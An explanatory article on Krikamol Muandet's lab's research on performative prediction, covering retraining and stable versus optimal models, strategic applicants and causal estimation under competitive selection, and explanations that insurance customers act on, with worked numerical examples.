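# Krikamol Muandet's research on predictions that change what they predict

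## The question Muandet asks and the framework he builds on

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic on a road brings more drivers onto it. Standard machine learning leaves out such effects by assuming that new data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Economists have worried about the problem since the 1920s, but a general theory for machine learning dates only from 2020.

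Krikamol Muandet leads the Rational Intelligence Lab at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. Before he turned to predictions that change what they predict, he studied data that shift for other reasons. According to CISPA, he wrote his doctorate on kernel methods, which compare data points through a similarity function, and led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen from 2018 to 2022. He joined CISPA in 2022 and received tenure in 2026. His group uses kernels to represent whole distributions as single mathematical objects, which CISPA's *Research Group Muandet* connects with making models robust when the data change.

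Three papers from the group are about changes that the model itself causes. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2024), with Kiet Vo as first author, is about applicants who respond to a selection rule. A 2026 paper, also led by Vo, is about explanations that people act on. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Julian Rodemann and co-authors work out how well a model can learn from data it has altered.

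### Muandet's statement of the problem

Muandet gave his fullest public account of the problem in a September 2026 interview, *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review* (Theobald, 2026). He compares today's models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who must infer the world from a limited view of it, and says the models can rarely step outside to check. He aims to build machines that learn rationally when their knowledge is incomplete, the incentives around them are misaligned, and the world keeps changing.

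Muandet gives an example of each. A skin-cancer detector that has seen images from only one hospital may be overconfident about patients with other skin tones or pictures from other cameras. A loan model that learns from biased past decisions may repeat the bias. Once applicants know that an AI is deciding, they may also learn to game it, so the model no longer operates under the conditions that produced its training data. A navigation app recommends the fastest route, millions of drivers follow the advice, and the route becomes congested.

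Performative prediction covers the last two. Loan applicants change the data on purpose to get a particular decision, while the app's prediction fails because so many drivers trust it, even though they aren't trying to fool the app.

Muandet raised this concern when he was about to join CISPA. He told Theobald (2022), in *Dr. Krikamol Muandet to become new CISPA faculty member*, that people might come to exploit the mechanisms of AI systems deliberately, which would change the model's underlying data, and that how to account for this in training was an open problem. His group's page lists feedback loops and strategic manipulation under regulation, alongside the question of how to govern the deployment of models so that AI is trustworthy and equitable. The tools it names come largely from economics and include mechanism design and social choice theory. The lab's founding manifesto, which Koltermann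 describes in *Rational Intelligence Lab*, also sets the goal of integrating intelligent systems into society accountably. Muandet told Koltermann that an AI application can be accurate and still seem irrational to its users.

None of this is a position on the alignment of advanced AI, in the sense of getting very capable systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The misaligned incentives in the 2026 interview are those of the people who deal with a model, and the interview does not cover AI alignment. Muandet does mention it elsewhere. In the abstract of his Munich talk *Machine Learning at the Edge of Ignorance* (2026), he lists safety risks and misalignment with hallucination and distribution shift as signs that models have trouble at the limits of their knowledge. His recruitment notice of July 2026, *Fully-funded PhD and postdoc positions at CISPA, Saarbrücken, Germany*, includes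 "Multi-agent learning and AI alignment" among the lab's topics. He does not elaborate in either text. He argues for trustworthy AI with more everyday examples, such as the loan, the diagnosis and the route home.

### Putting the model's effect into the mathematics

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the subject back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that invalidated it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the outcomes that each possible forecast would cause can be plotted as an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to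 the right edge. The curve has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, applied the idea to machine learning, where predictions come from a model with adjustable parameters θ and concern many individuals at once. Their central device is a transition map, the usually unknown rule that turns the current data distribution and the deployed model into the next distribution. In their version, which they call a distribution map and write D(θ), the next distribution depends only on the deployed model. Deploying the same model twice, a year apart, must therefore produce the same data distribution. This assumption fails for borrowers who carry debts from one year to the next, and later papers have extended the framework to cases where the past matters.

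Almost nothing can be proved without some limit on how much the data change in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, piled higher where values are more likely, the distance between two heaps is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. A transition map has sensitivity ε if changing the model's parameters by some amount never moves the data distribution by more than ε times that amount. When ε = 0, the data don't depend on the model and the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning.

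### Retraining, with a worked example

Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to it, and deploy that one. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised procedure repeated risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss. If the procedure converges, it converges to a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

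The same paper illustrates this with a coin flip. Each person has a feature X, which is −1 or 1 with equal chance. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the natural link between feature and outcome and εθ is what using the model adds to that link. The model predicts that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

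With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone. People with X = 1 then have a 60% chance of Y = 1, so the refitted model has θ = 0.1. Deploying it raises their chance to 62.5%, so the next refit gives θ = 0.125, and the one after that gives 0.131. Each new value of θ is μ plus ε times the old one, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε), which is about 0.133.

| Deployed θ | Predicted chance of Y = 1 when X = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Expected loss |
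|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.2328 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

Retraining works here because the coin reacts mildly. The general theorem also involves two properties of the loss. Its strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best value, and its smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two deployed models differ by some distance, the models refitted to their respective data differ by at most εβ/γ times that distance. When ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below one, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point, leaving at most that fraction of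 the previous gap. For the coin, γ and β both equal 2 and the factor is 0.25, which matches the gap's fall to a quarter in each round: 0.133, 0.033, 0.008, 0.002.

In the proof, a sharply curved loss keeps the refitted model near the best value for the current data, while the shift caused by the last deployment moves that best value. The process converges if the curvature is strong enough relative to the shift.

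Retraining can fail to converge when the theorem's conditions don't hold. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 otherwise. Retraining then jumps between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists, because a tiny change in θ can flip the outcome for the whole population. In another, the data can react as weakly as one likes, but the loss is linear in θ, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 even though 0 is a stable model. Strong convexity mostly speeds up training in ordinary machine learning, where a loss without it still leads to the best model, but here the guarantee of convergence depends on it. Since the training losses of deep neural networks are not even convex in their parameters, the theorem does not directly cover them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that weakens the requirement by measuring sensitivity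 in terms of the predictions instead of the parameters.

The theorem above assumes that the institution sees the entire distribution after each deployment. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues still obtain convergence to a small neighbourhood of the stable model, but the sample size in their theorem grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so a dataset with dozens of features would need a very large sample. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a later, less demanding result, which shows that a method that updates the model on one data point at a time also reaches the stable model when ε is below γ/β, provided its steps shrink on a suitable schedule.

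### Why the stable model need not be the best

The last row of the table shows the performatively optimal model, which retraining never reaches. This model has the lowest loss once the change it causes is counted. For the coin, it lies at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2 and has a loss of 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable model.

It wins while making worse predictions, in one sense. It gives people with X = 1 a 70% chance when their actual chance is 65%. To see how that can pay, split the expected loss into its two sources:

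loss = [1/4 − (μ + εθ)²] + [(μ + εθ) − θ]²

The first bracket is the randomness of the outcome itself, which no prediction can remove. It is largest for a fair coin and falls as the coin becomes more lopsided. The second is the squared error in the predicted probability. At the stable model this error is zero, so the whole 0.2322 is randomness. The optimal model has an error of 0.0025, but it does better overall because its exaggerated predictions push the coin further from 50–50, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the randomness to 0.2275.

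When a prediction makes itself less likely to come true, as in the navigation example, the best model instead understates the link between feature and outcome, because a stronger prediction would weaken that link. When ε is −0.25, the stable value is 0.08 and the optimum is 0.067.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving the data to a place where low loss is easier to reach. Suppose an institution that has deployed the stable model tests the optimal one on its current data. The optimal model's loss is 0.2367, worse than the 0.2322 of the model in use, so rejecting it looks sensible. Its loss would fall to 0.2300 only after it was deployed and the data shifted. Even if the institution began with the optimal model, retraining would move the model away from the optimum, to 0.15, then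 0.1375, and back towards 0.133.

They therefore compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears contradicts what one already believes. An institution can check whether its model is stable using data it already has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would need to know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. This complicates Muandet's call for systems that adapt to a changing world, since retraining is a form of adaptation and can settle on a model that is consistent with its own effects but not optimal.

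Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly with the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The difference between stable and optimal models therefore matters little when reactions are weak. The bound can be very loose, though. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, it is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.067. Searching for the optimum directly is harder, because the loss as a function of the deployed model can be non-convex even when the loss on any fixed dataset is convex, and standard methods can then fail.

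The optimum may not be desirable, because "optimal" refers to the institution's loss. A lender could in principle reduce its prediction error by making doubtful borrowers certain to default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that the scope for steering depends on market power. A firm that cannot change its users' behaviour can only learn, and in a simple model of competition, market power falls to zero with just two firms offering perfect substitutes. Sebastian Zezulka, a doctoral student at Tübingen and the first speaker in the lab's seminar series, raises a sharper objection. In the abstract that Muandet's lab circulated in *Introducing the Rational Intelligence Seminar Series* (2025), Zezulka calls it misguided either to build performative effects into the prediction or to steer outcomes, and would instead keep predictions of what will happen separate from predictions of what would happen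 under a different decision. The view is Zezulka's own, but it bears on the framework because a single loss figure combines how well a model describes people with how it affects them, and the coin example shows that the two can conflict.

### When people change their features to obtain a decision

Strategic classification offers a reason why the data change, which the framework so far leaves open. A decision maker, such as a bank, deploys a classifier, and each agent may change some features to obtain a better decision. The standard model assumes that agents know the classifier and choose the features that give them the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of the change. Adding up these responses across the population yields the transition map, so strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. The decision maker's best choice, given that agents move second, is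 the performatively optimal model. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the two literatures differ mainly in the kind of assumption they make. Strategic models specify what agents want, while performative prediction only requires that the data respond smoothly.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the connection on a credit-scoring dataset with 18,357 people and ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of the features: how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they hold. Each applicant shifts these in the direction opposite to the model's weights, and shifts them further when changes are easier to make. How easy they are to make plays the role of ε. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed when it was large. The theorem's conditions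 were stricter than necessary in this experiment. Only one tested value, ε = 0.01, met the condition for full retraining. A version that takes one small gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although no tested value met its own, stricter condition. Since the responses came from a formula, the experiment shows how retraining behaves if applicants act this way, but not whether real applicants do.

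Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that gives reason to doubt the assumption that agents are perfectly rational. If even a small share of people do not respond strategically, the stable models of the standard theory can disappear. The assumption also implies abrupt jumps in behaviour near a decision threshold, which often do not match what people do, and it leads to optimal rules that place an especially heavy burden on applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose adding noise to the agents' responses, which smooths out the jumps.

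The simulation also assumes that applicants' chance of default stays the same when they change their features, and this assumption matters more for Muandet's group. Such a change is gaming, which improves only the score. Closing an unused credit line may well be gaming, but paying down a debt may make a borrower safer. That would be improvement, a change in the real outcome as well as the score. To distinguish gaming from improvement, a bank has to know which features cause repayment. The sensitivity ε does not provide that information, because it limits only how far the data can move.

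## Selecting applicants who respond to the rule, 2023–2024

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) made the link between improvement and causal knowledge precise in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. But if skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise only the score. Miller and colleagues define the improvement a classifier causes as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. If that difference is not positive, the classifier encourages gaming.

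Their main theorem shows that anyone who could reliably design classifiers that bring about improvement could also work out which features cause which. If the second of two linked features is treated as the outcome, and people can change only the first, at no cost, then a classifier can improve the second only if the first causes it. Trying to design one such classifier for each link would therefore reveal the direction of every link, which generally can't be determined from records alone.

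A decision maker still need not use only causal features. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier relies entirely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome, and people still improve, because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. Miller and colleagues also stress that causal knowledge can be obtained through experiments.

### The published rule as an experiment

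Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) pointed out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that a decision maker runs an experiment of this kind whenever it publishes a new rule and watches how people respond. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) built an estimation method on a similar idea in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*. In their example, a college predicts applicants' college grades from their high-school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. A privileged background can raise both SAT scores and later college grades, so ordinary regression attributes some of the effect of background to the SAT. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder.

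An instrumental variable can separate the features' effect on the outcome from the confounder's. It must change the features, affect the outcome only through them, and be independent of the confounder. The published weights meet these conditions if the college chooses them without regard to who is applying. The college estimates how much the features change when the weights change, then how much the outcomes change, and combines the two estimates to obtain the causal parameters θ\*, which measure how much each feature affects the outcome. Harris and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the SAT had no effect on college grades. In ordinary regression, 100 extra SAT points appeared to raise grades by about 0.05 grade points, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to the true value.

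In that simulation, the college sees every applicant's college grades. A real college sees the grades only of students it admits, and *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) shows that this biases the method's estimates. Suppose the college moves weight from school grades to the SAT and, as a result, admits more students from privileged families, who would have earned higher college grades under any rule. Among admitted students, the weights are now correlated with family background, even though the college set them independently of the applicants, and the regression again wrongly attributes the higher grades to the SAT.

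Vo and colleagues checked this by using Harris and colleagues' original set-up but keeping the outcomes of only a quarter of the students in each round. The method still worked when that quarter was chosen at random, but it gave a biased estimate when the quarter was made up of the students with the highest predicted grades.

### How applicants respond to the weights

In Vo and colleagues' model, an applicant starts with baseline features b and can add to them through effort a. A matrix E converts effort into features, so the final features are x = b + Ea. The college publishes weights θ and scores each applicant by the weighted sum x·θ. The real outcome is x·θ\* + o, where o stands for everything else that affects college grades, including background, and is correlated with b.

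Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Applicants choose their effort a to maximise γ(x·θ) − ½‖a‖², where x is their features, θ is the college's published weights, and γ is how much they care about this college's score. Their best response is a = γEᵀθ, where the matrix E converts effort into changes in features. This effort scales with the weights and changes the applicants' features by γEEᵀθ.

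Suppose that effort converts one for one into either feature, that γ = 1, and that θ\* = (0, 0.5), so school grades affect the outcome and the SAT does not. The features then move by exactly θ. If the college publishes the weights (1, 0), applicants raise their SAT scores by one unit. Their weighted score rises by 1 but their real outcome does not change, which is pure gaming. The weighted score also rises by 1 under the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), but the outcome rises by 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The college therefore cannot determine from the scores alone how much of the change is real.

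### Picking strong applicants and motivating them

If the college cared about all applicants equally, it would choose (0, 1), which produces the most improvement. Vo and colleagues assume instead that it wants the best average outcome among the students it admits. That average has two parts:

average outcome of admitted students = average of (b·θ\* + o) among them + γθᵀEEᵀθ\*

The first part is how well the admitted students would have done without extra effort, which depends on whom the college picks. The second is the improvement the rule causes. The same weights determine both, so the college may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

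To solve for the best rule, Vo and colleagues assume that the first part is linear in the weights, αᵀθ + β, and that the weights have length at most 1. Without a limit on length, the college could call forth any amount of effort by publishing larger weights. A linear function under this limit is largest when the weights point in the direction of its coefficients, so the optimal rule (Theorem 3.1) is

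θ_AO = (α + γEEᵀθ\*) / ‖α + γEEᵀθ\*‖

Now suppose α = (0.5, 0). The SAT still has no effect on college grades, but students with higher scores tend to have backgrounds that will help them at college. The numerator is (0.5, 0) + (0, 0.5), and dividing it by its length gives weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

| Published weights (SAT, school grades) | Gain from picking stronger applicants | Improvement | Total |
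|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71), optimal for the college | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The college gains 0.21 by moving from (0, 1) to its optimal rule, while improvement falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Applicants now spend half of their effort on a test that does not improve their later grades. The optimal rule corresponds to a performatively optimal model and, like that model, is best only by the institution's own measure.

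The college can find this rule without any causal knowledge. Under these assumptions, its objective is linear in the weights, so it can try several rules, record the average outcome of the students it admits under each, and fit a linear model. It needs the causal parameters only if it must also protect the applicants' interests.

### The proposed regulation

Vo and colleagues propose that a benevolent regulator, such as a government, should require the angle between θ_AO and EEᵀθ\* to be less than 90 degrees. This guarantees that the rule never makes outcomes worse. Suppose that high school grades mostly indicated lenient schools, so that α = (0.5, −1). The optimal rule would be (0.71, −0.71), applicants would let their grades slip, and outcomes would fall by 0.35. The regulation forbids that rule but still permits (0.71, 0.71), which loses nearly a third of the possible improvement. A stricter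 condition, that α and EEᵀθ\* point the same way, would remove the conflict, but whether it holds depends on the applicants and how the college selects them.

The optimal rule also gives inaccurate predictions, since its weights generally differ from θ\*. Vo and colleagues argue that some applicants therefore lose a chance of admission that accurate predictions would have given them. They bound the loss for the case where the college's best rule also maximises improvement, baselines follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the chance of admission rises with the score by at most L per point. The probability that an applicant's chance falls by more than M is then at most

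Φ( (−M/L − λ) / (σ‖θ_AO − θ\*‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is how much more the applicants' effort adds to their score under θ_AO than under θ\*.

Suppose α in the running example now points towards school grades. Then θ_AO is (0, 1), λ is 0.75 and the distance between the two rules is 0.5. If σ = 1 and L = 0.5, at most 2.9% of applicants lose more than ten percentage points.

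The reassurance comes largely from λ, because people work harder under θ_AO and their scores go up. Higher scores help them only if a given score always gives the same chance of admission. At a college with a fixed number of places, everyone's score can rise without anyone's chances improving, and the bound does not cover that case.

### How two proportional rules cancel the confounding

The regulation depends on EEᵀθ\*, so the college has to estimate causal effects from admitted students alone. Vo and colleagues propose that the college publish the same weights scaled differently in two rounds, for example (0.3, 0.4) in one and (0.6, 0.8) in the other, and admit people by rank, so that higher-ranked applicants have a higher chance of a place.

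1. All applicants convert effort equally well, so they all move their features by the same amount. Ranking them by their final features gives the same order as ranking them by their baselines.
2. Doubling every weight doubles every baseline score and leaves the order unchanged. The college therefore admits the same kind of students in both rounds, with the same distribution of baselines and backgrounds.
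3. Applicants still put in twice as much effort in the second round, so the features of the admitted students do change.
4. Subtracting one round's average outcome from the other's cancels the contribution of background. What remains is the change in average features multiplied by θ\*.

This is Theorem 3.4. In the example, the average features of admitted students rise by (0.3, 0.4) between the two rounds and their average outcome rises by 0.2, so 0.3θ₁\* + 0.4θ₂\* = 0.2. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the college repeats the exercise in another direction, publishing (0.4, 0.3) and then (0.8, 0.6). This gives 0.4θ₁\* + 0.3θ₂\* = 0.15, and the only solution to both equations is (0, 0.5). With real data the averages are noisy, so the college collects many such pairs and fits a regression to the differences, a method Vo and colleagues call mean-shift linear regression.

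### Why rival colleges have to coordinate

With several colleges, applicants respond to a weighted sum of all the published rules, and each student can enrol at only one college. Suppose college A doubles its weights as the method requires, while college B switches from school grades to the SAT. A makes offers to the same kind of students as before, but B now attracts some of the students with high SAT scores who used to enrol at A, so the background of A's students changes between the two rounds and no longer cancels.

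Vo and colleagues therefore propose a cooperative protocol. All colleges select by rank, and in the same two rounds each publishes a multiple of its own earlier weights. The weights and the multiple can differ between colleges. Each college then makes offers to the same kind of students in both rounds, and if students choose among their offers in the same way each time, the same kind of students enrol. Each college can then recover its own causal parameters (Theorem 3.8). A college that follows the method alone gets a biased estimate.

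Each college's optimal rule has the same form as before, but only under the strong assumption that rivals' rules raise or lower the quality of its intake by an amount that does not depend on its own rule. This assumption often fails in real competition. For example, if a rival stops admitting students with high SAT scores, other colleges gain more from weighting the SAT.

### What the simulations found

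Vo and colleagues tested their results on synthetic applicants from two groups. Average baselines are 800 on the SAT and 1.8 in school grades for the disadvantaged group, and 1,000 and 2.2 for the advantaged group. The part of college grades that the features don't explain averages 0.5 for the disadvantaged group and 1.5 for the advantaged group. A unit of effort adds 10 SAT points or 1 grade point. Each round has 1,000 applicants, and a college admits the half with the highest scores.

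The causal parameters are centred on 0 for SAT score and 0.5 for school grades. Vo and colleagues describe these values as inferred from real data, which overstates their basis, because Harris and colleagues chose them for simplicity. Harris and colleagues' regression on 1,000 real students gave 0.0015 per SAT point and 0.59 per point of school grades, so 100 more SAT points went with 0.15 more grade points at college.

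With one college, the optimal rule gave admitted students an average outcome of 2.530, compared with 2.511 for both the causal parameters and weights from ordinary regression, each with a standard error of 0.006. The gain is probably real but less than 1%, so a college in this setting would lose little by using the causal weights. With two colleges, the optimal rule did better by 0.014 to 0.023, whatever the other college did. Those differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.03, so they only weakly support the claim that the rule is best against every rival.

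The results on estimation are clearer. Mean-shift regression converged to the true parameters, while ordinary regression and the instrumental-variable method did not. As the college became more selective, the instrumental-variable estimates got worse, but mean-shift regression was largely unaffected. Two colleges obtained unbiased estimates only when they synchronised their rules. When a third college joined two that were already cooperating, all three had more accurate estimates after 100 rounds, which gives a college some reason of its own to take part.

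### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimation depends most on the assumption that all applicants convert effort into features at the same rate. If private tutoring makes privileged applicants' effort more productive, doubling the weights moves them past others in the ranking, and background no longer cancels out. Harris and colleagues' simulation gave disadvantaged students a lower return on effort, while Vo and colleagues gave everyone the average return. In a sensitivity analysis, Vo and colleagues let the conversion matrix vary between applicants and, separately, replaced the linear link between baseline and final features with an S-shaped one. Their method performed worse in both cases, but still at least as well as the alternatives. Because the alternatives were already biased, this does not show that the method's estimates remain accurate enough to enforce a regulation.

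The method also needs applicants to work harder when the weights double, but selection by rank gives them little reason to. Doubling every weight changes nobody's position, so an applicant who understands the rule and cares only about getting in would make the same effort in both rounds. Their features would not change, and the equation would reduce to 0 = 0. The model avoids this by assuming that applicants value the score itself. That may be reasonable when the score also determines something like the size of a scholarship, but it's harder to defend when it only decides admission. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that applicants invest effort to pass the classifier with reasonably high probability.

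That paper also relaxes the assumption of full information, which in Vo and colleagues' model means that applicants know every college's exact weights. Applicants in the paper may not fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another. A student who does not know that studying for one exam also helps with another may choose the wrong kind of effort and improve less. Muandet's group later studied what a decision maker should disclose when it does not publish the whole model.

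Linearity is a problem for the optimal rule in particular. Selection by rank admits the same people whether the weights are (0.3, 0.4) or (0.6, 0.8), so the quality of the people admitted cannot grow in proportion to the length of the weight vector. Quality can be linear in the weights only among vectors of equal length. Vo and colleagues found that the relationship was not fully linear in their own simulation, but their rule still did best.

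Later work is also more flexible about the cost of effort. Vo and colleagues estimate how effort converts into features but assume that its cost is quadratic. In *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost from people's features before and after a model's deployment. They allow the cost to be any Bregman divergence, a broad family that includes squared distance, but assume that the benefit people seek is known. In one of their examples, a learner who assumes the wrong cost may end up with larger errors than one who predicts zero for everybody.

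The assumption that applicants share preferences is doubtful wherever they care about distance, fees or subject. Vo and colleagues' sensitivity analysis covers only one college, so it does not test this assumption. The protocol is also demanding for the regulator, who must get every competing college to select by rank and coordinate the timing of its rules with the others, over enough rounds to cover several directions. During those rounds, applicants face weights that the colleges chose for estimation. Vo and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose this, and they leave strategic cooperation between colleges to future work.

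### When the prediction itself changes the outcome

In all of these models, the score affects the outcome only through what applicants do beforehand. A credit score can also affect the outcome directly, through the interest rate the bank charges. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study this direct effect in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They ask what outcome a person with the same features would have had under a different prediction. If a bank could answer this from its records, it could judge a new model before deploying it.

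The obstacle is that most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Records then contain no two people with identical features and different predictions, so they cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is not identifiable in general from such records, even when the bank has logged every prediction. They give three conditions under which it is:

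- **Randomised predictions.** If the model adds random noise to its predictions, similar people receive different ones, and the bank can compare their outcomes. The comparison extends only to predictions that the noise could have produced.
- **An overparameterised model.** The deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. If that relationship is a straight line and the model's predictions are curved, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This requires the two effects to add up, with the effect of the prediction being linear.
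- **Discrete predictions.** If the model only sorts people into classes, those just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical but receive different predictions. A jump in outcomes at the threshold reveals the effect. Extending the result to people far from the threshold again requires the two effects to add up.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the conditions on American census data with simulated effects of prediction. When one of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an extra input still predicted well after a new model replaced the old one. When none held, adding the old predictions worsened performance.

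A bank can use this approach with records from a single deployed model, whereas mean-shift regression requires a series of deliberately chosen rules. But the approach assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcome, so it does not address the selection problem that Vo and colleagues set out to solve. It also excludes borrowers who change their features in response to the model. Neither model covers a borrower who pays down a debt to improve a credit score and then gets a cheaper loan that is easier to repay.

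## Explanations that people act on, 2025–2026

In the group's 2024 paper on selection, applicants know the exact weights a college will apply to them. Few insurers would publish their pricing models in such detail, because competitors could copy them and customers would understand little of a model with billions of parameters. European data-protection law nevertheless requires institutions to tell people the basis of automated decisions, under provisions often called a right to explanation. Institutions usually give a partial account of the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026; first posted in February 2025) examines how people can harm themselves by acting on a partial account and which kind of explanation would prevent it.

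### When acting on an explanation does harm

Their main example is car insurance. A customer submits a driving record and details of the car, and the insurer's model g predicts the cost of future accidents, which determines the premium. The insurer sends a quote with an explanation. The customer can then make changes, such as installing a device that records how the car is driven, and apply again. The same model g makes the final prediction. The customer's utility is

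u(x) = −g(x) − c(x)

where x is the customer's features on reapplying and c(x) is the cost of changing to them from the original features x₀. This cost differs between customers, and the insurer does not know it. A response is non-harmful if it leaves utility no lower than changing nothing would, which means that the prediction must fall by at least as much as the change costs.

Many explanations consist of a simplified model f that approximates g. A Taylor expansion matches the slope, and often the curvature, of g at the customer's current features. LIME, a widely used method, here fits a straight line to g's predictions near that point. Vo and colleagues assume that customers treat f as the real model and choose the change that looks best under it. Suppose f predicts a premium cut of 3 for a change that costs 2, but the real cut is 1. The customer expects to gain 1 and instead loses 1.

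Theorem 3.2 gives a condition that f must meet if it is never to cause such a loss, whatever the customer's costs:

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x) for every x with g(x) < g(x₀)

f must not overstate the gain from any change that lowers the score. The proof generalises the example by constructing a customer for any f that overstates the gain from such a change. For this customer, the change costs more than the real gain but less than the apparent one, and every other change is too expensive.

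This requirement is strict, since an insurer's actual customers may not include anyone with those costs. It is also not quite sufficient, because f could still show a saving for a change that really raises the premium. Vo and colleagues prove that harm is impossible if the inequality holds for all changes, including those that raise the premium.

Straight-line approximations easily violate the condition. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk is x² and the customer starts at x = 5. According to the tangent line at that point, moving to x = 2 would lower the prediction by 30. But the curve flattens on the way down, so the real reduction is 21. The move costs 27, so the customer expects to gain 3 but loses 6.

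Feature importance scores are even harder to act on. SHAP, a popular method for computing them, compares a customer's features with those of the population. In another example from the paper, raising a feature from its current value of 4 always lowers the customer's predicted risk. Yet the feature's SHAP score is −3 if the population's values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly from 2 to 8. The customer therefore cannot tell from the sign whether to raise or lower the feature.

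### Recommending an action and stating its result

Vo and colleagues propose that the insurer instead recommend a specific change and state the prediction that would result. They call this an action recommendation-based explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which typically describe the smallest change that would produce a desired prediction, are one kind, but the insurer may choose the change in any other way.

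They assume that the customer either follows the recommendation or changes nothing, and follows it only if their utility would be at least as high as before. The customer can make this comparison exactly because they know their current premium, the premium on offer and the personal cost of the change. For example, they would decline a change that costs them 2 and lowers their premium by 1. Under these assumptions, no recommendation can do harm, even one chosen at random.

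Action recommendations can also produce any non-harmful response that another explanation could (Proposition 3.4). For example, if seeing a simplified model would lead a customer to buy a safer car and benefit, the insurer can instead recommend that car and state the resulting premium, and the customer will follow the recommendation.

However, the insurer may not know which change to recommend. Suppose three customers have identical records but different costs. A simplified model could lead each of them to make a different change, but if they all receive the same recommendation, each can only accept it or change nothing. Vo and colleagues therefore assume conditional homogeneity, meaning that customers with the same features who receive the same explanation respond in the same way. Theorem 3.6 then shows that for any non-harmful explanation method, some method of recommending actions produces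 the same responses across the population. An insurer that wants to avoid harm can thus limit its search to action recommendations, whatever its objective.

The assumption allows customers to differ in hidden ways that don't affect their responses. Vo and colleagues point out that it is weaker than the usual premise in information design, that the institution knows exactly how people will respond. They suggest that an insurer could ask customers whether they would rather take a driving course or install a device. But the theorem requires the assumption to hold for every explanation method, including simplified models, where a small difference in costs can change a customer's best response. A short survey is unlikely to measure costs that precisely.

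### Training the model and the recommendations together

The team first tested the no-harm property on 100 simulated agents with a single feature and the model g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. Second-order Taylor expansions led 49% of the agents to lower their own utility and LIME led 95%, while random action recommendations harmed none.

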